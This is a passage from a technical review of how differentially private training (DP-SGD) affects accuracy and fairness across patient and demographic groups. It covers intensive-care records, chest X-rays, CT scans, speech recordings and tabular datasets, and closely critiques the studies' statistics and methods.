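One theory predicts heavy losses for rare subpopulations, while the other lets the loss vanish whatever the group's size. Much of the difference comes from the non-private model each uses for comparison. Mangold and colleagues assume a minimum curvature, so replacing one record can move the non-private parameters by at most 2Λ/(μn). With a large dataset, that model can hardly memorize a rare example, so preventing memorization has little effect on its accuracy. Feldman compares private learning with the best possible learner, which memorizes freely. His comparison is closer to deep learning, where large neural networks often fit nearly all their training labels.

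A theorem from 2026 gives an idea of the group sizes at which privacy matters. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the probability of a yes separately for each group. One term comes from ordinary sampling and another from privacy. Let m be the typical number of the group's training examples close enough to a given person to inform the estimate. Leaving out constants and other logarithms, the sampling term is 1/√m and the privacy term is √ln(1/δ)/(εm). The two are equal when

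$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵, m is about 1,150 at ε = 0.1, 12 at ε = 1 and just over 1 at ε = 3. With more than m similar examples, the shortage of data limits accuracy more than privacy does. These are upper bounds and so only a rough guide, but they are consistent with the group-privacy calculation that the privacy definition matters most when ε is well below 1.

The 2026 review *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* quotes a harsher limit, a minimum disparity of order 1/(ε√(np)) for a minority with share p of n records. This can't hold in general for the disparity that privacy adds, because the review also puts the noise in a private statistic at about 1/(εn). Dividing that by the group's share gives 1/(εnp), which is much smaller. For a minority of 400 people at ε = 1, the first formula gives 5 per cent and the second 0.25 per cent.

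Estimating each group separately is also the worst case for a small group, because it uses nothing from the rest of the data. If a model trained without the group classifies 90 per cent of its members correctly, q is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the minimum error that group privacy imposes is a fifth as large. People who resemble nobody else in the data don't get this reduction. They also have the most to gain from privacy, since *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that attackers could identify who was in the training data more often for members of minority subgroups than for other people.

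## Intensive-care records and chest X-rays: the first clinical tests

Patients who resemble nobody else in the data are common in medicine. In a cohort of 250 million patients, almost a quarter of those with hypertension had a unique sequence of treatments. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues cite this figure in *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) to show how varied patients are. They tested whether DP-SGD is usable on such data and whether it harms minority patients more than others.

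### Two datasets at three privacy levels

The first dataset came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records. It covered the first intensive-care stays of 21,877 patients between 2001 and 2012. About 71 per cent of the patients were white and 8 per cent were Black. Models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, stay longer than three days, or need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). About half the patients stayed longer than three days, but only about 7 per cent died.

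The second dataset contained 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 findings. Some findings were very rare, such as hernias, which appeared in about 0.3 per cent of the images.

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared ordinary training with two versions of DP-SGD. The "low privacy" version used a clipping bound of 5 and a noise multiplier of 0.1, and the "high privacy" version set both to 1. The low-privacy version gave practically no privacy guarantee, since its ε was never below 159,000. The table shows AUROC for each model.

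| Task | Model | No privacy | Low privacy | High privacy | ε at high privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Death | Recurrent network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Long stay | Recurrent network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
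| Vasopressors | Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| X-ray findings | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Predictions of death, the rarest of the three intensive-care outcomes, worsened most. A batch of 64 patients contained only four or five deaths on average, so noise could easily hide what those records had in common. The researchers concluded that DP-SGD in its current form was not suited to health care.

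### Why the gaps between groups did not widen

Private training did not widen the gaps between Black and white patients in MIMIC-III or between men and women in the X-ray data, although the researchers had expected it to. Without privacy, logistic regression predicted death better for white patients than for Black patients, by 0.04 AUROC. At high privacy, it predicted death better for Black patients, by 0.02. On the X-rays, the difference between the sexes shrank from 0.014 to 0.004.

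Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the severe loss of accuracy, since gaps also close when a model performs near chance for everyone. That explanation fits the X-ray network and the recurrent network that predicts death.

With high privacy, logistic regression still predicted vasopressor use with an AUROC of 0.77, and the gap between ethnic groups was only 0.002. Without privacy, the gap was 0.007 in the other direction. This is modest evidence that private training need not widen the gap even when the model remains useful.

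The yes-or-no predictions of death are less informative. For logistic regression, the gaps in positive predictions, sensitivity and specificity were all 0.000, even at low privacy, where AUROC was still 0.76. A model that predicted survival for everyone would produce the same zeros. The logistic regression probably still ranked patients by risk but gave almost nobody a high enough score to count as a predicted death.

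The data also included too few deaths among Black patients to measure a small gap. Only about 80 died over the twelve years, and no more than about 13 in any year. In a year with six deaths and 150 survivors, the measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.11 if the true value were 0.8. Averaging over eleven years would reduce the standard error to about 0.03, nearly as large as the original gap.

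### Whose records influence a prediction

The researchers suspected that standard fairness measures were missing some of the harm, so they also used influence functions, which estimate how a training record affects the loss on a particular test patient without retraining the model.

Suppose the parameters θ̂ minimize the average training loss, and one record z then receives a small extra weight τ. The minimum moves by about −τH⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian of the training loss. Taking the inner product with the gradient of the test patient's loss gives the change in that loss per unit of τ:

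$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

For example, if a model has one parameter and the loss ½(θ − x)², and its training records average 1, then θ̂ = 1 and H = 1. For a training record of 2 and a test value of 3, the gradients are −1 and −2, so I = −2. Giving the record more weight lowers the test loss, so the record is helpful. Suriyakumar and colleagues call positive values helpful, so they presumably reversed the sign of this formula.

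They added up the influence of each group's records on predictions of death. The table gives the average over test patients and the standard deviation.

| Test patients | Privacy | Influence of white patients' records | Influence of Black patients' records | Group labelled most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | None | 0.29 ± 2.40 | 0.71 ± 1.40 | White |
| White | Low | −0.22 ± 0.70 | −0.03 ± 0.17 | White |
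| White | High | −0.11 ± 3.94 | 0.03 ± 1.35 | White |
| Black | None | 0.48 ± 1.39 | 0.44 ± 2.19 | Black |
| Black | Low | −0.23 ± 0.75 | −0.03 ± 0.18 | White |
| Black | High | −0.40 ± 4.10 | 0.12 ± 1.45 | White |

With privacy, white patients' records became the ones labelled most helpful for predicting Black patients' outcomes. The label also switched from patients who died to patients who survived. Without privacy, the records of those who died were labelled most helpful, with an average influence of 2.28 ± 6.91, compared with −1.07 ± 7.25 for survivors. At high privacy, survivors' records were labelled most helpful, although their average was −0.14 ± 4.69, compared with 0.04 ± 1.34 for those who died. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that private training gives majority groups unfair influence.

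The averages don't support that reading. At high privacy, Black patients' records were on average slightly helpful for Black test patients, while white patients' records were harmful. The label probably goes to the group with the largest single value. White patients outnumbered Black patients by about nine to one, so their combined influence could vary more in both directions. They were also labelled the most harmful group in every row.

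The standard deviations exceed the averages because a group's records helped with some patients and hurt with others. A large spread alone doesn't make an average unreliable, but there were few Black test patients. With 150, the high-privacy average of 0.12 would have a standard error of 0.12.

The method also requires a smooth, convex loss, so the researchers could apply it only to logistic regression. It assumes that the parameters minimize the training loss, which the noisy parameters from DP-SGD do not.

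The lists of individual patients are more worrying. For each of 100 test patients, the paper gives the identification numbers of the most helpful and most harmful training patients. With and without privacy, every helpful patient's number begins with 97, 98 or 99, and every harmful patient's number begins with 100 to 103. Numbers of very different sizes, such as 985, 9980 and 98995, appear together, as they would in an alphabetical list. Because these numbers have no medical meaning, the pattern probably comes from a programming error that confused patients' positions in the list with their influence. If the same error affected the group totals, the finding about ethnicity is also unreliable.

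### Was privacy to blame for the X-ray result?

The X-ray network already performed close to chance at an ε of about 174,000, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. Reducing ε to 0.84 lowered AUROC by only another 0.02. The strict privacy budget therefore cannot explain most of the loss, and the training recipe is a more likely cause.

Each small batch of 64 images was split into 16 microbatches of four. TensorFlow Privacy averages the gradients within each microbatch and clips the average, so each batch supplies at most 16 clipped gradients instead of 64. In the low-privacy setting, the sum of these gradients has a length of at most 80. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per parameter, but DenseNet-121 has about 7 million parameters, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 1,300, at least 16 times that of the sum. In the 2019 digit experiment, the noise was only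 about twice as long as the largest possible sum.

As in the Reddit experiment, even this much noise gave very little privacy, because a clipped gradient of length 5 is ten times the standard deviation of the noise in its direction.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also took the X-ray hyperparameters from an earlier non-private study. Both the standard DenseNet-121 and their recurrent network use batch normalization, which undermines the privacy guarantee, so even the ε values reported for these models are doubtful.

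Better pre-training has since given much better results on the same NIH images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.737 at ε ≤ 1 for a network pre-trained on other chest X-rays. Pre-training on ImageNet, as in the 2020 study, gave 0.592, and training from scratch gave 0.502. The 2026 study used a different network and predicted five findings instead of 14, so the comparison with 2020 is loose. Still, it shows that a network can learn from these images under strict privacy. The 2020 warning against off-the-shelf use is better supported, because private training lowered the ImageNet network's AUROC by 17 points.

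### Less privacy for rare patients

Suriyakumar and colleagues reject weaker privacy protection for rare patients, even if those patients lose the most accuracy. They argue that it could reinforce existing biases against minorities and deepen minorities' mistrust of medical institutions. Their example is Black mothers in the United States, who die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers. They say it would be unethical to make such patients choose between a prediction that might reveal a past abortion and a private one that leads to worse care.

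The argument is strong because the people who would give up protection have the most to fear from exposure, but it doesn't solve the accuracy problem. The researchers suggest tracking each patient's actual privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case for everyone. Many typical patients lose less privacy than the budget allows, so a method that accounted for this could adjust clipping for each patient and give rare patients more influence. They also suggest stricter rules for releasing data to companies than for letting hospitals and researchers use it. Hospitals and researchers could then train on the full data.

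### Group results in later clinical studies

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025 and found only five that examined results by group. Three of the five came from one research team, some of whose members also wrote the review. The true number is at least slightly higher, because the review's reference list omits the 2020 study.

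A study of speech disorders found larger accuracy losses in some age groups, whereas a study of X-rays and CT scans found that losses depended on how difficult the diagnosis was, not on group size. The review also qualifies the 2020 conclusion about accuracy. Models often remained clinically acceptable at ε near 10, especially in imaging, but many lost substantial accuracy at ε near 1.

*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024) used about 200 hours of recordings from 2,839 German speakers. At ε = 7.51, overall accuracy fell from 99.1 to 95.3 per cent, and the gap between the sexes stayed below 2 points for every condition. At ε = 0.87, the gap reached 6.5 points for one disorder.

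Age made more difference:

| Task and age | Training speakers with this label | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 7.51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleft lip and palate, under 15 | 290 | 99.83% | 96.14% |
| Cleft lip and palate, 15 to 30 | 37 | 97.76% | 87.43% |
| Healthy speech, under 15 | 690 | 99.56% | 95.33% |
| Healthy speech, 15 to 30 | 325 | 98.72% | 96.57% |

Group size alone doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. The older group had fewer examples than the children in both tasks, yet it lost nearly three times as much accuracy as they did in detecting clefts and only half as much in recognizing healthy speech.

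A model that never detected a cleft would match the 87 per cent accuracy for speakers aged 15 to 30, because 141 of the 162 test speakers in that group had no cleft. The private model did detect some clefts, but its sensitivity was 13.8 percentage points lower than for children, a difference that is imprecise because the group included only 21 patients. The privacy guarantee was also weaker than ε alone implies. The researchers set δ to 0.001 with 1,979 training speakers, which in the worst case allows about two speakers, on average, to be fully exposed.

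Other work on patient records measures different kinds of harm. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* compares patients by severity of illness. At ε = 8, private training raised estimated mortality by 0.6 per cent for the mildest cases and 4.6 per cent for moderate ones, but lowered it by 4 per cent for the most severe. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* uses MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. DP-SGD made the model rely more on ethnicity and type of insurance, and the noise disturbed predictions most for patients who died in hospital. *SoftAdaClip* (2025), which proposes a change to clipping, compares demographic groups in intensive-care records by loss rather than accuracy.

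## Pre-trained models on large collections of medical images

The X-ray network of 2020 performed close to chance under DP-SGD, so its results give little idea of how a useful private model would treat different patients. By 2024, two teams had trained private X-ray models that performed within a few points of non-private ones. Both teams started from pre-trained networks and compared performance across groups of patients.

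### Age, sex and diagnosis in 193,311 X-rays

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays of 45,016 patients at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Radiologists had labelled the images for eight findings. The network had 4.9 million parameters and was pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection of chest X-rays. The table gives the network's average AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

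| Patients | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 | Points lost at ε = 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 153,502 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 6.6 |
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
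| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |

Patients under 30 supplied less than 3 per cent of the training images, but they had the highest AUROC at every privacy level and lost the least under private training. Their lead over patients aged 80 and above grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29. Private training therefore widened the age gap somewhat, but in favour of the smallest group, the reverse of the 2019 pattern.

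The researchers think young people's X-rays are easier to read because young patients cooperate better during the examination and disease stands out against a cleaner background. These X-rays probably also share most of the relevant features with those of older patients, as images of men did with images of women in the smile detector, so it mattered little that an average batch of 128 images included fewer than four from young patients.

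Mohammadi and colleagues write in their review that stronger privacy benefited some underrepresented groups here. The benefit was only relative to other patients, since the AUROC for patients under 30 still fell by 5.2 points.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues compared each group's accuracy with that of other patients. They called the difference the statistical parity difference, a term that usually refers to rates of positive predictions. Between no privacy and ε = 0.29, the advantage of patients under 30 grew from 4 percentage points to about 7. The disadvantage of patients over 80 shrank from 2.7 points to 1.6, although their AUROC fell slightly further below the average.

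The published standard deviations are about 4 points for nearly every group and supposedly come from resampling the test images. But Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report only 0.2 or 0.3 points in their 2026 study, for a test set of almost the same size from the same hospital. The 4 points probably describe how much the eight findings differ from one another, in which case they don't indicate how precise the group results are.

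The loss in AUROC from private training also varied by diagnosis. At ε = 7.89, AUROC fell by 3.8 points for congestion but 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. The test set contained 3,275 positive images of each, and the researchers had split the patients at random, so a difference in the number of cases is unlikely to explain the gap.

Across all eight findings, the correlation between sample size and loss of AUROC was 0.06. Findings that the non-private model detected well tended to lose less, with a correlation of 0.44. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters and sample size does not, but eight points are too few to establish either claim. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from −0.67 to 0.73 for the first correlation and from −0.38 to 0.87 for the second. The evidence is weaker than eight points would suggest, because three of the conditions are counted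 twice, once for each lung.

### Age gaps in a small set of CT scans

The same researchers trained a network to detect pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT scans of 1,625 patients, 975 of them in the training set. They had no pre-trained weights for these three-dimensional images. AUROC was 99.7 per cent without differential privacy, 99.3 at ε = 8, 95.6 at ε = 1.06 and 86.8 at ε = 0.29.

At small ε, accuracy began to differ by age. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9.0 points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for other patients, and 9.5 points lower for the third quarter by age than for other patients. Without private training, neither difference exceeded about 1 point.

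The oldest quarter of patients had the highest AUROC, 89.2 per cent, so performance did not decline steadily with age. Each quarter had only 75 to 86 test patients, and the averages come from three training runs. The share of patients with cancer also ranged from 27 per cent in the youngest quarter to 68 per cent in the third. A noisy model that tends to predict "no tumour" will be more accurate for a group with few tumours, even if it ranks patients equally well in every group.

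The privacy level is also uncertain. The researchers calculated the sampling rate as 512 out of all 1,625 scans, but only 975 were available for training. If batches averaged 512 scans, the true rate was 0.53 instead of 0.31, and by the rough rule given earlier, ε was about two thirds higher than reported.

### Intersecting groups and 20 training runs

In 2023, Berrada and colleagues pre-trained a much larger network, with 72 million parameters, on 14 million ordinary photographs. They then fine-tuned all of its layers on two American collections of chest X-rays.

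| Collection | Images | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 89.97 | 89.24 | 86.34 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.14 | 79.53 | 76.40 |

The loss of 0.7 points on CheXpert at ε = 8 is imprecise because the official test set has only 668 images, whereas the loss of 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR was measured on about 32,000.

Berrada and colleagues measured each group's disparity by subtracting its AUROC from that of the whole population. They grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex, race and insurance, and also by sex and age together and by sex and race together. They trained the private and non-private models 20 times each and averaged the results. At ε = 8, the disparities were similar with and without privacy. The result was much the same on CheXpert, which records only age and sex.

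The appendices qualify this a little. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparities by race and sex were greater in the private models than in the non-private one, while those by age and insurance were smaller. Privacy at ε = 8 did not make the model consistently less fair, but the largest disparities tended to grow as privacy was tightened from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5.

### Did group size matter after all?

Berrada and colleagues also plotted the difference between each group's private and non-private disparities against group size. They write that the differences centre on zero regardless of size. But on MIMIC-CXR, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope of the fitted line runs from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.23 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes zero.

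The caption gives neither the unit nor the order of subtraction. If AUROC runs from 0 to 1, the line changes by between 0.6 and 3.2 points for every 10,000 patients or images, which would be large beside the overall loss of 1.6 points from private training. If AUROC is in per cent, the change is at most 0.03 points and has no practical importance. Larger groups fared worse under private training if the researchers subtracted the non-private disparity from the private one, but smaller groups did if they subtracted in the opposite order.

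The interval is probably also too narrow, because the groups overlap and all 20 runs share one test set. An 85-year-old woman, for example, belongs to the women, the patients over 80 and the women over 80. Averaging the runs removes the randomness of training, but not the chance involved in which few patients represent a small group. On CheXpert, the interval is centred almost exactly on zero.

Fitting a straight line is a poor way to test the 2019 finding, because a few very large groups largely determine the slope, while the harm it describes should appear in the smallest groups. The regression therefore neither confirms nor rules out an effect of group size.

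### Networks without pre-training

Berrada and colleagues say that their fairness result also holds for models trained from scratch. Those models classify CIFAR-10 photographs, so they provide no direct evidence about medicine, but the experiments do test what happens when a class becomes rare.

With equal numbers of each class, accuracy was 93 per cent without privacy and 81 per cent at ε = 8, and it varied more across classes in the private network. When the researchers stopped the non-private training early, at about 80 per cent accuracy, the worst class did about as badly as in the private network. They conclude that the problem is low accuracy in general, not a tendency of DP-SGD to harm certain classes.

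This control is useful, but it does not measure how much accuracy a group loses because of privacy. Someone free to train without privacy would continue past 80 per cent, so the worst class still loses the accuracy that further training would have given it.

When the researchers kept only half or a quarter of the cat pictures, the private network still did about as well on cats as a non-private network of similar overall accuracy. But when they kept a tenth, about 500, the private network never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75 per cent. Cars are easier to recognize, but when the researchers kept a tenth of the car pictures, the private network was also much less accurate on cars than a non-private network of the same overall accuracy.

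The paper's own appendix contains a clear case of the unequal accuracy loss found in 2019. As with the 500 rare 8s in the 2019 study, the cause must be DP-SGD or its settings, not the privacy guarantee itself.

The appendix also shows how unreliable single runs can be. In 50 private runs at ε = 8, overall accuracy stayed between 77 and 81 per cent, but the worst class varied from run to run. In some runs, the network recognized only about 45 per cent of the cats. Averaging the parameters over the course of training removed much of this variation.

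### What may have changed since 2019

The later X-ray models differ from the early experiments in pre-training, batch size, normalization and the amount of tuning for private training. The table compares the X-ray studies, with AUROC in per cent.

| Study and images | Pre-training | Batch size | Normalization | No privacy | ε near 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2020 study, NIH | ImageNet | 64 | Batch | 84 | 49 |
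| Berrada and colleagues, CheXpert | 14 million photographs | 4,096 | None | 90.0 | 86.3 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), Aachen | Chest X-rays | 128 | Group | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2026), CheXpert | ImageNet | 128 | Layer | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2026), CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 128 | Layer | 83.5 | 78.0 |

All the later studies avoided batch normalization. Berrada and colleagues rank using a network that works well without it as their most important improvement, followed by larger batches, careful choice of the noise multiplier and parameter averaging. Group normalization was the most common substitute in the medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, but they found no method best for every task.

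Large batches are not essential, since the 2024 and 2026 studies used batches of only 128 images. In the 2026 CheXpert runs at ε ≤ 1, the noise vector was about 60 times as long as the longest possible sum of clipped gradients, a worse ratio than the one that probably ruined the 2020 X-ray network. But the 2026 runs used a very low learning rate, which lets noise average out over tens of thousands of steps, and the network that started from chest X-rays had little left to learn.

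Batch size and tuning seem to matter more when the pre-training images are unlike the private ones. On CheXpert, both Berrada and colleagues and the 2026 study used networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. At ε = 1, Berrada and colleagues' network lost 3.6 points and the 2026 network lost 14.6. Berrada and colleagues used batches 32 times as large, but they also had about ten times as many photographs for pre-training and nearly twice as many X-rays, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

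Larger batches raise a small group's n/z limit at each step. For a group making up 1 per cent of CheXpert, the limit near ε = 1 was 25 in the batches that Berrada and colleagues used and about 1 in those of the 2026 study. Over a whole run, however, the smaller number of steps offsets most of the gain from larger batches, as in the digit experiment.

The best settings for private training can also differ greatly from those for non-private training. In the 2024 study, the private network used ten times the learning rate of the non-private one and a different activation function. The researchers left out data augmentation, the random rotation and flipping of training images, because it reduced the private model's accuracy. Berrada and colleagues also left it out. Systematic sweeps over training settings test more directly how such choices affect fairness.

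### How the starting point affects group gaps

In the 2026 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned the same network design from different starting points. They used five collections from four countries, with 591,884 X-rays in total, and trained the network to detect the same five findings in each. They measured AUROC for each sex and for three age bands (under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 and over). The table gives averages over the five collections.

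| Starting point | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 | Lowest group AUROC, ε ≤ 1 | Fall in lowest group AUROC | Fall in overall AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pre-training | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| 1.7 billion web images, without labels | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
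| Chest X-rays, private pre-training | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7 | 9.3 | 7.3 |

Without pre-training, the private network had the smallest age gap because it performed close to chance for every group. The network pre-trained on chest X-rays had the next smallest gap and was useful for every group. Its lowest group AUROC was 28 points higher than that of the network without pre-training. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the worst group's AUROC along with the gap.

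Even with pre-training on chest X-rays, the age gap grew by half a point, so some of the extra loss remained. A change that small could easily be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. The measurements by age are also very poor for one of the five collections, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. It records an age for only 16 per cent of its test images, and 69 of those show patients of 70 or over. About three of the 69 have a collapsed area of lung, one of the five findings, yet this collection counts for a fifth of every average in the table.

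The oldest age band had the lowest AUROC in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting point. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mention that DP-SGD weakens learning most for small groups in which the findings are unusually rare or common. Group size is a doubtful explanation, because the youngest band was the smallest in three of the five test sets, as it was in the 2024 study. A more plausible explanation is that older patients' images are harder to classify, because these patients often have several conditions at once.

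The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pre-training. In private training, the two networks that started from chest X-rays used half the learning rate of the others. They had also learned to detect the same five findings beforehand. On VinDr-CXR at ε ≤ 1, the conventionally pre-trained network performed best after 184 steps of private training, compared with 3,772 for the network that started from ImageNet.

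### Whose data and which groups

A network that needs so little private training gets most of its ability from the pre-training data, which the guarantee does not cover. That matters little for public photographs, but MIMIC-CXR consists of patients' X-rays. The private pre-training in the last row of the table protects these too, with ε = 7.93 for each MIMIC-CXR image. When the later fine-tuning used ε ≤ 1, private pre-training lowered average AUROC by another 4.9 points and the lowest group AUROC by 8.5. Some of the unequal loss therefore returned when the guarantee also covered pre-training.

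Pre-training can also introduce group differences. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two non-private networks pre-trained on photographs of the retina. Patients over 70 supplied 3.6 per cent of the images for one network and 51.8 per cent for the other. The network pre-trained on younger patients detected diabetic eye disease with an AUROC 7.3 points higher than the other network's for patients under 40 and 4.7 points lower for those over 70. A private model that starts from such a network may differ in accuracy between age groups before DP-SGD has any effect.

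In all three X-ray studies, the guarantee protects each image, not each patient. The Aachen patients had an average of 4.3 images. The standard conversion turns a guarantee of ε = 7.89 per image into about ε = 32 for a patient with four images. Seriously ill people tend to have more X-rays, so the patients with the most sensitive records probably get the weakest protection. The CT guarantee does protect each patient, because each contributed only one scan.

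These studies include few very small groups. The smallest group in the 2024 X-ray study had 4,279 training images, far more than the 500 the private network had when it failed on cats. Neither that study nor the 2026 one could compare patients by race, and both focused on common findings. Berrada and colleagues included race, but they warn that a group may need some minimum size before private training works as well for it as ordinary training does. They don't know what that size is, and they expect it to depend on the data and on how much the groups have in common.

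## Tests across fairness measures and training settings

The later X-ray networks did well partly because researchers chose settings to suit private training. Badly chosen settings might explain the unequal losses in earlier experiments. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that most earlier studies tuned a network for ordinary training and then added DP-SGD with few other changes. They argue that tuning the private model directly often removes the extra disparity.

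### Private networks with their own settings

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used five tabular datasets. Two were California census samples, one for predicting employment and the other for predicting income. The others were Adult, the LSAC law-school records, used to predict whether a candidate will pass the bar exam, and the COMPAS criminal records, used to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On each dataset, they searched for the settings with the highest AUROC, once for ordinary training and once for DP-SGD. The DP-SGD grid had 864 combinations of learning rate, batch size, clipping bound, network depth and other choices. They then compared an ordinary network, a private network with the ordinary network's settings, and a private network with the settings chosen for DP-SGD.

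They grouped people by combined race and sex and recorded the largest gap between any two groups. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | AUROC, no privacy | AUROC, reused settings | AUROC, own settings | Largest gap, no privacy | Largest gap, reused settings | Largest gap, own settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | 88.4 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
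| Income | 88.8 | 81.6 | 88.2 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 22.3 |
| LSAC | 83.4 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Adult | 90.6 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| COMPAS | 69.0 | 53.5 | 68.6 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

Direct tuning recovered most of the lost AUROC on every dataset except LSAC. This is the study's strongest result, because the tuned networks trained with much more noise (ε = 5) than the networks with reused settings (ε = 27).

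The results on fairness are weaker. The study measured gaps in AUROC, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The tuned private network had a smaller gap than the ordinary one in 15 of the 20 combinations of dataset and measure. But reused settings had widened the gap in only 12 of the 20, so in the other eight there was no extra disparity for tuning to remove. Demelius and colleagues applied significance tests to the published figures and found that reused settings had clearly widened the AUROC gap only on the income data and Adult. Tuning removed the extra gap on the income data but not on Adult.

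Many of the groups were also tiny. For example, the employment test data included about 16 Native Hawaiian women. If eight of them had jobs and the true AUROC was 87 per cent, the measured value would have a standard error of about 9 points. The largest gap among 16 groups will often come from groups this small.

Worse, the three networks were apparently evaluated on different test sets. The accuracies published for Native Hawaiian women are consistent with a group of 13 people for the ordinary network, 15 for the private one with reused settings and 22 for the tuned one. The difference hardly affects AUROC over thousands of people, but with groups this small, the fall in the largest employment gap from 34 to 21 points could be mostly chance.

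### Six datasets with two groups each

In 2025 Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison with only two groups per dataset and ε = 5 for both private networks. They kept four of the tabular datasets and replaced the income data with two image collections. They compared men with women on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS. In the employment data they compared people who had difficulty seeing, about 2 per cent of the total, with everyone else. On CelebA the task was to tell men from women, and the groups were people with and without eyeglasses. On MNIST they made the 8s rare and compared them with the 2s.

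They tried 384 settings for private training on each of the three smaller tabular datasets and 150 random settings on each of the other datasets. Ordinary training has no clipping bound, so the private network that reused the settings from ordinary training used the best of three bounds. The table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points. The networks in the accuracy columns were chosen for accuracy, and those in the AUROC columns for AUROC.

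| Dataset | Accuracy gap, no privacy | Accuracy gap, reused settings | Accuracy gap, own settings | AUROC gap, no privacy | AUROC gap, reused settings | AUROC gap, own settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| LSAC | 2.0 | 2.2 | unclear | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| COMPAS | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Employment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
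| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

(For the tuned LSAC network the paper prints a gap of 9.2 points, but it also reports that tuning narrowed the gap, so the number is presumably a misprint.)

With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST. The increase ranged from 0.7 points on Adult to almost 25 on MNIST. The AUROC gap also widened on COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST, and on the employment data instead of Adult.

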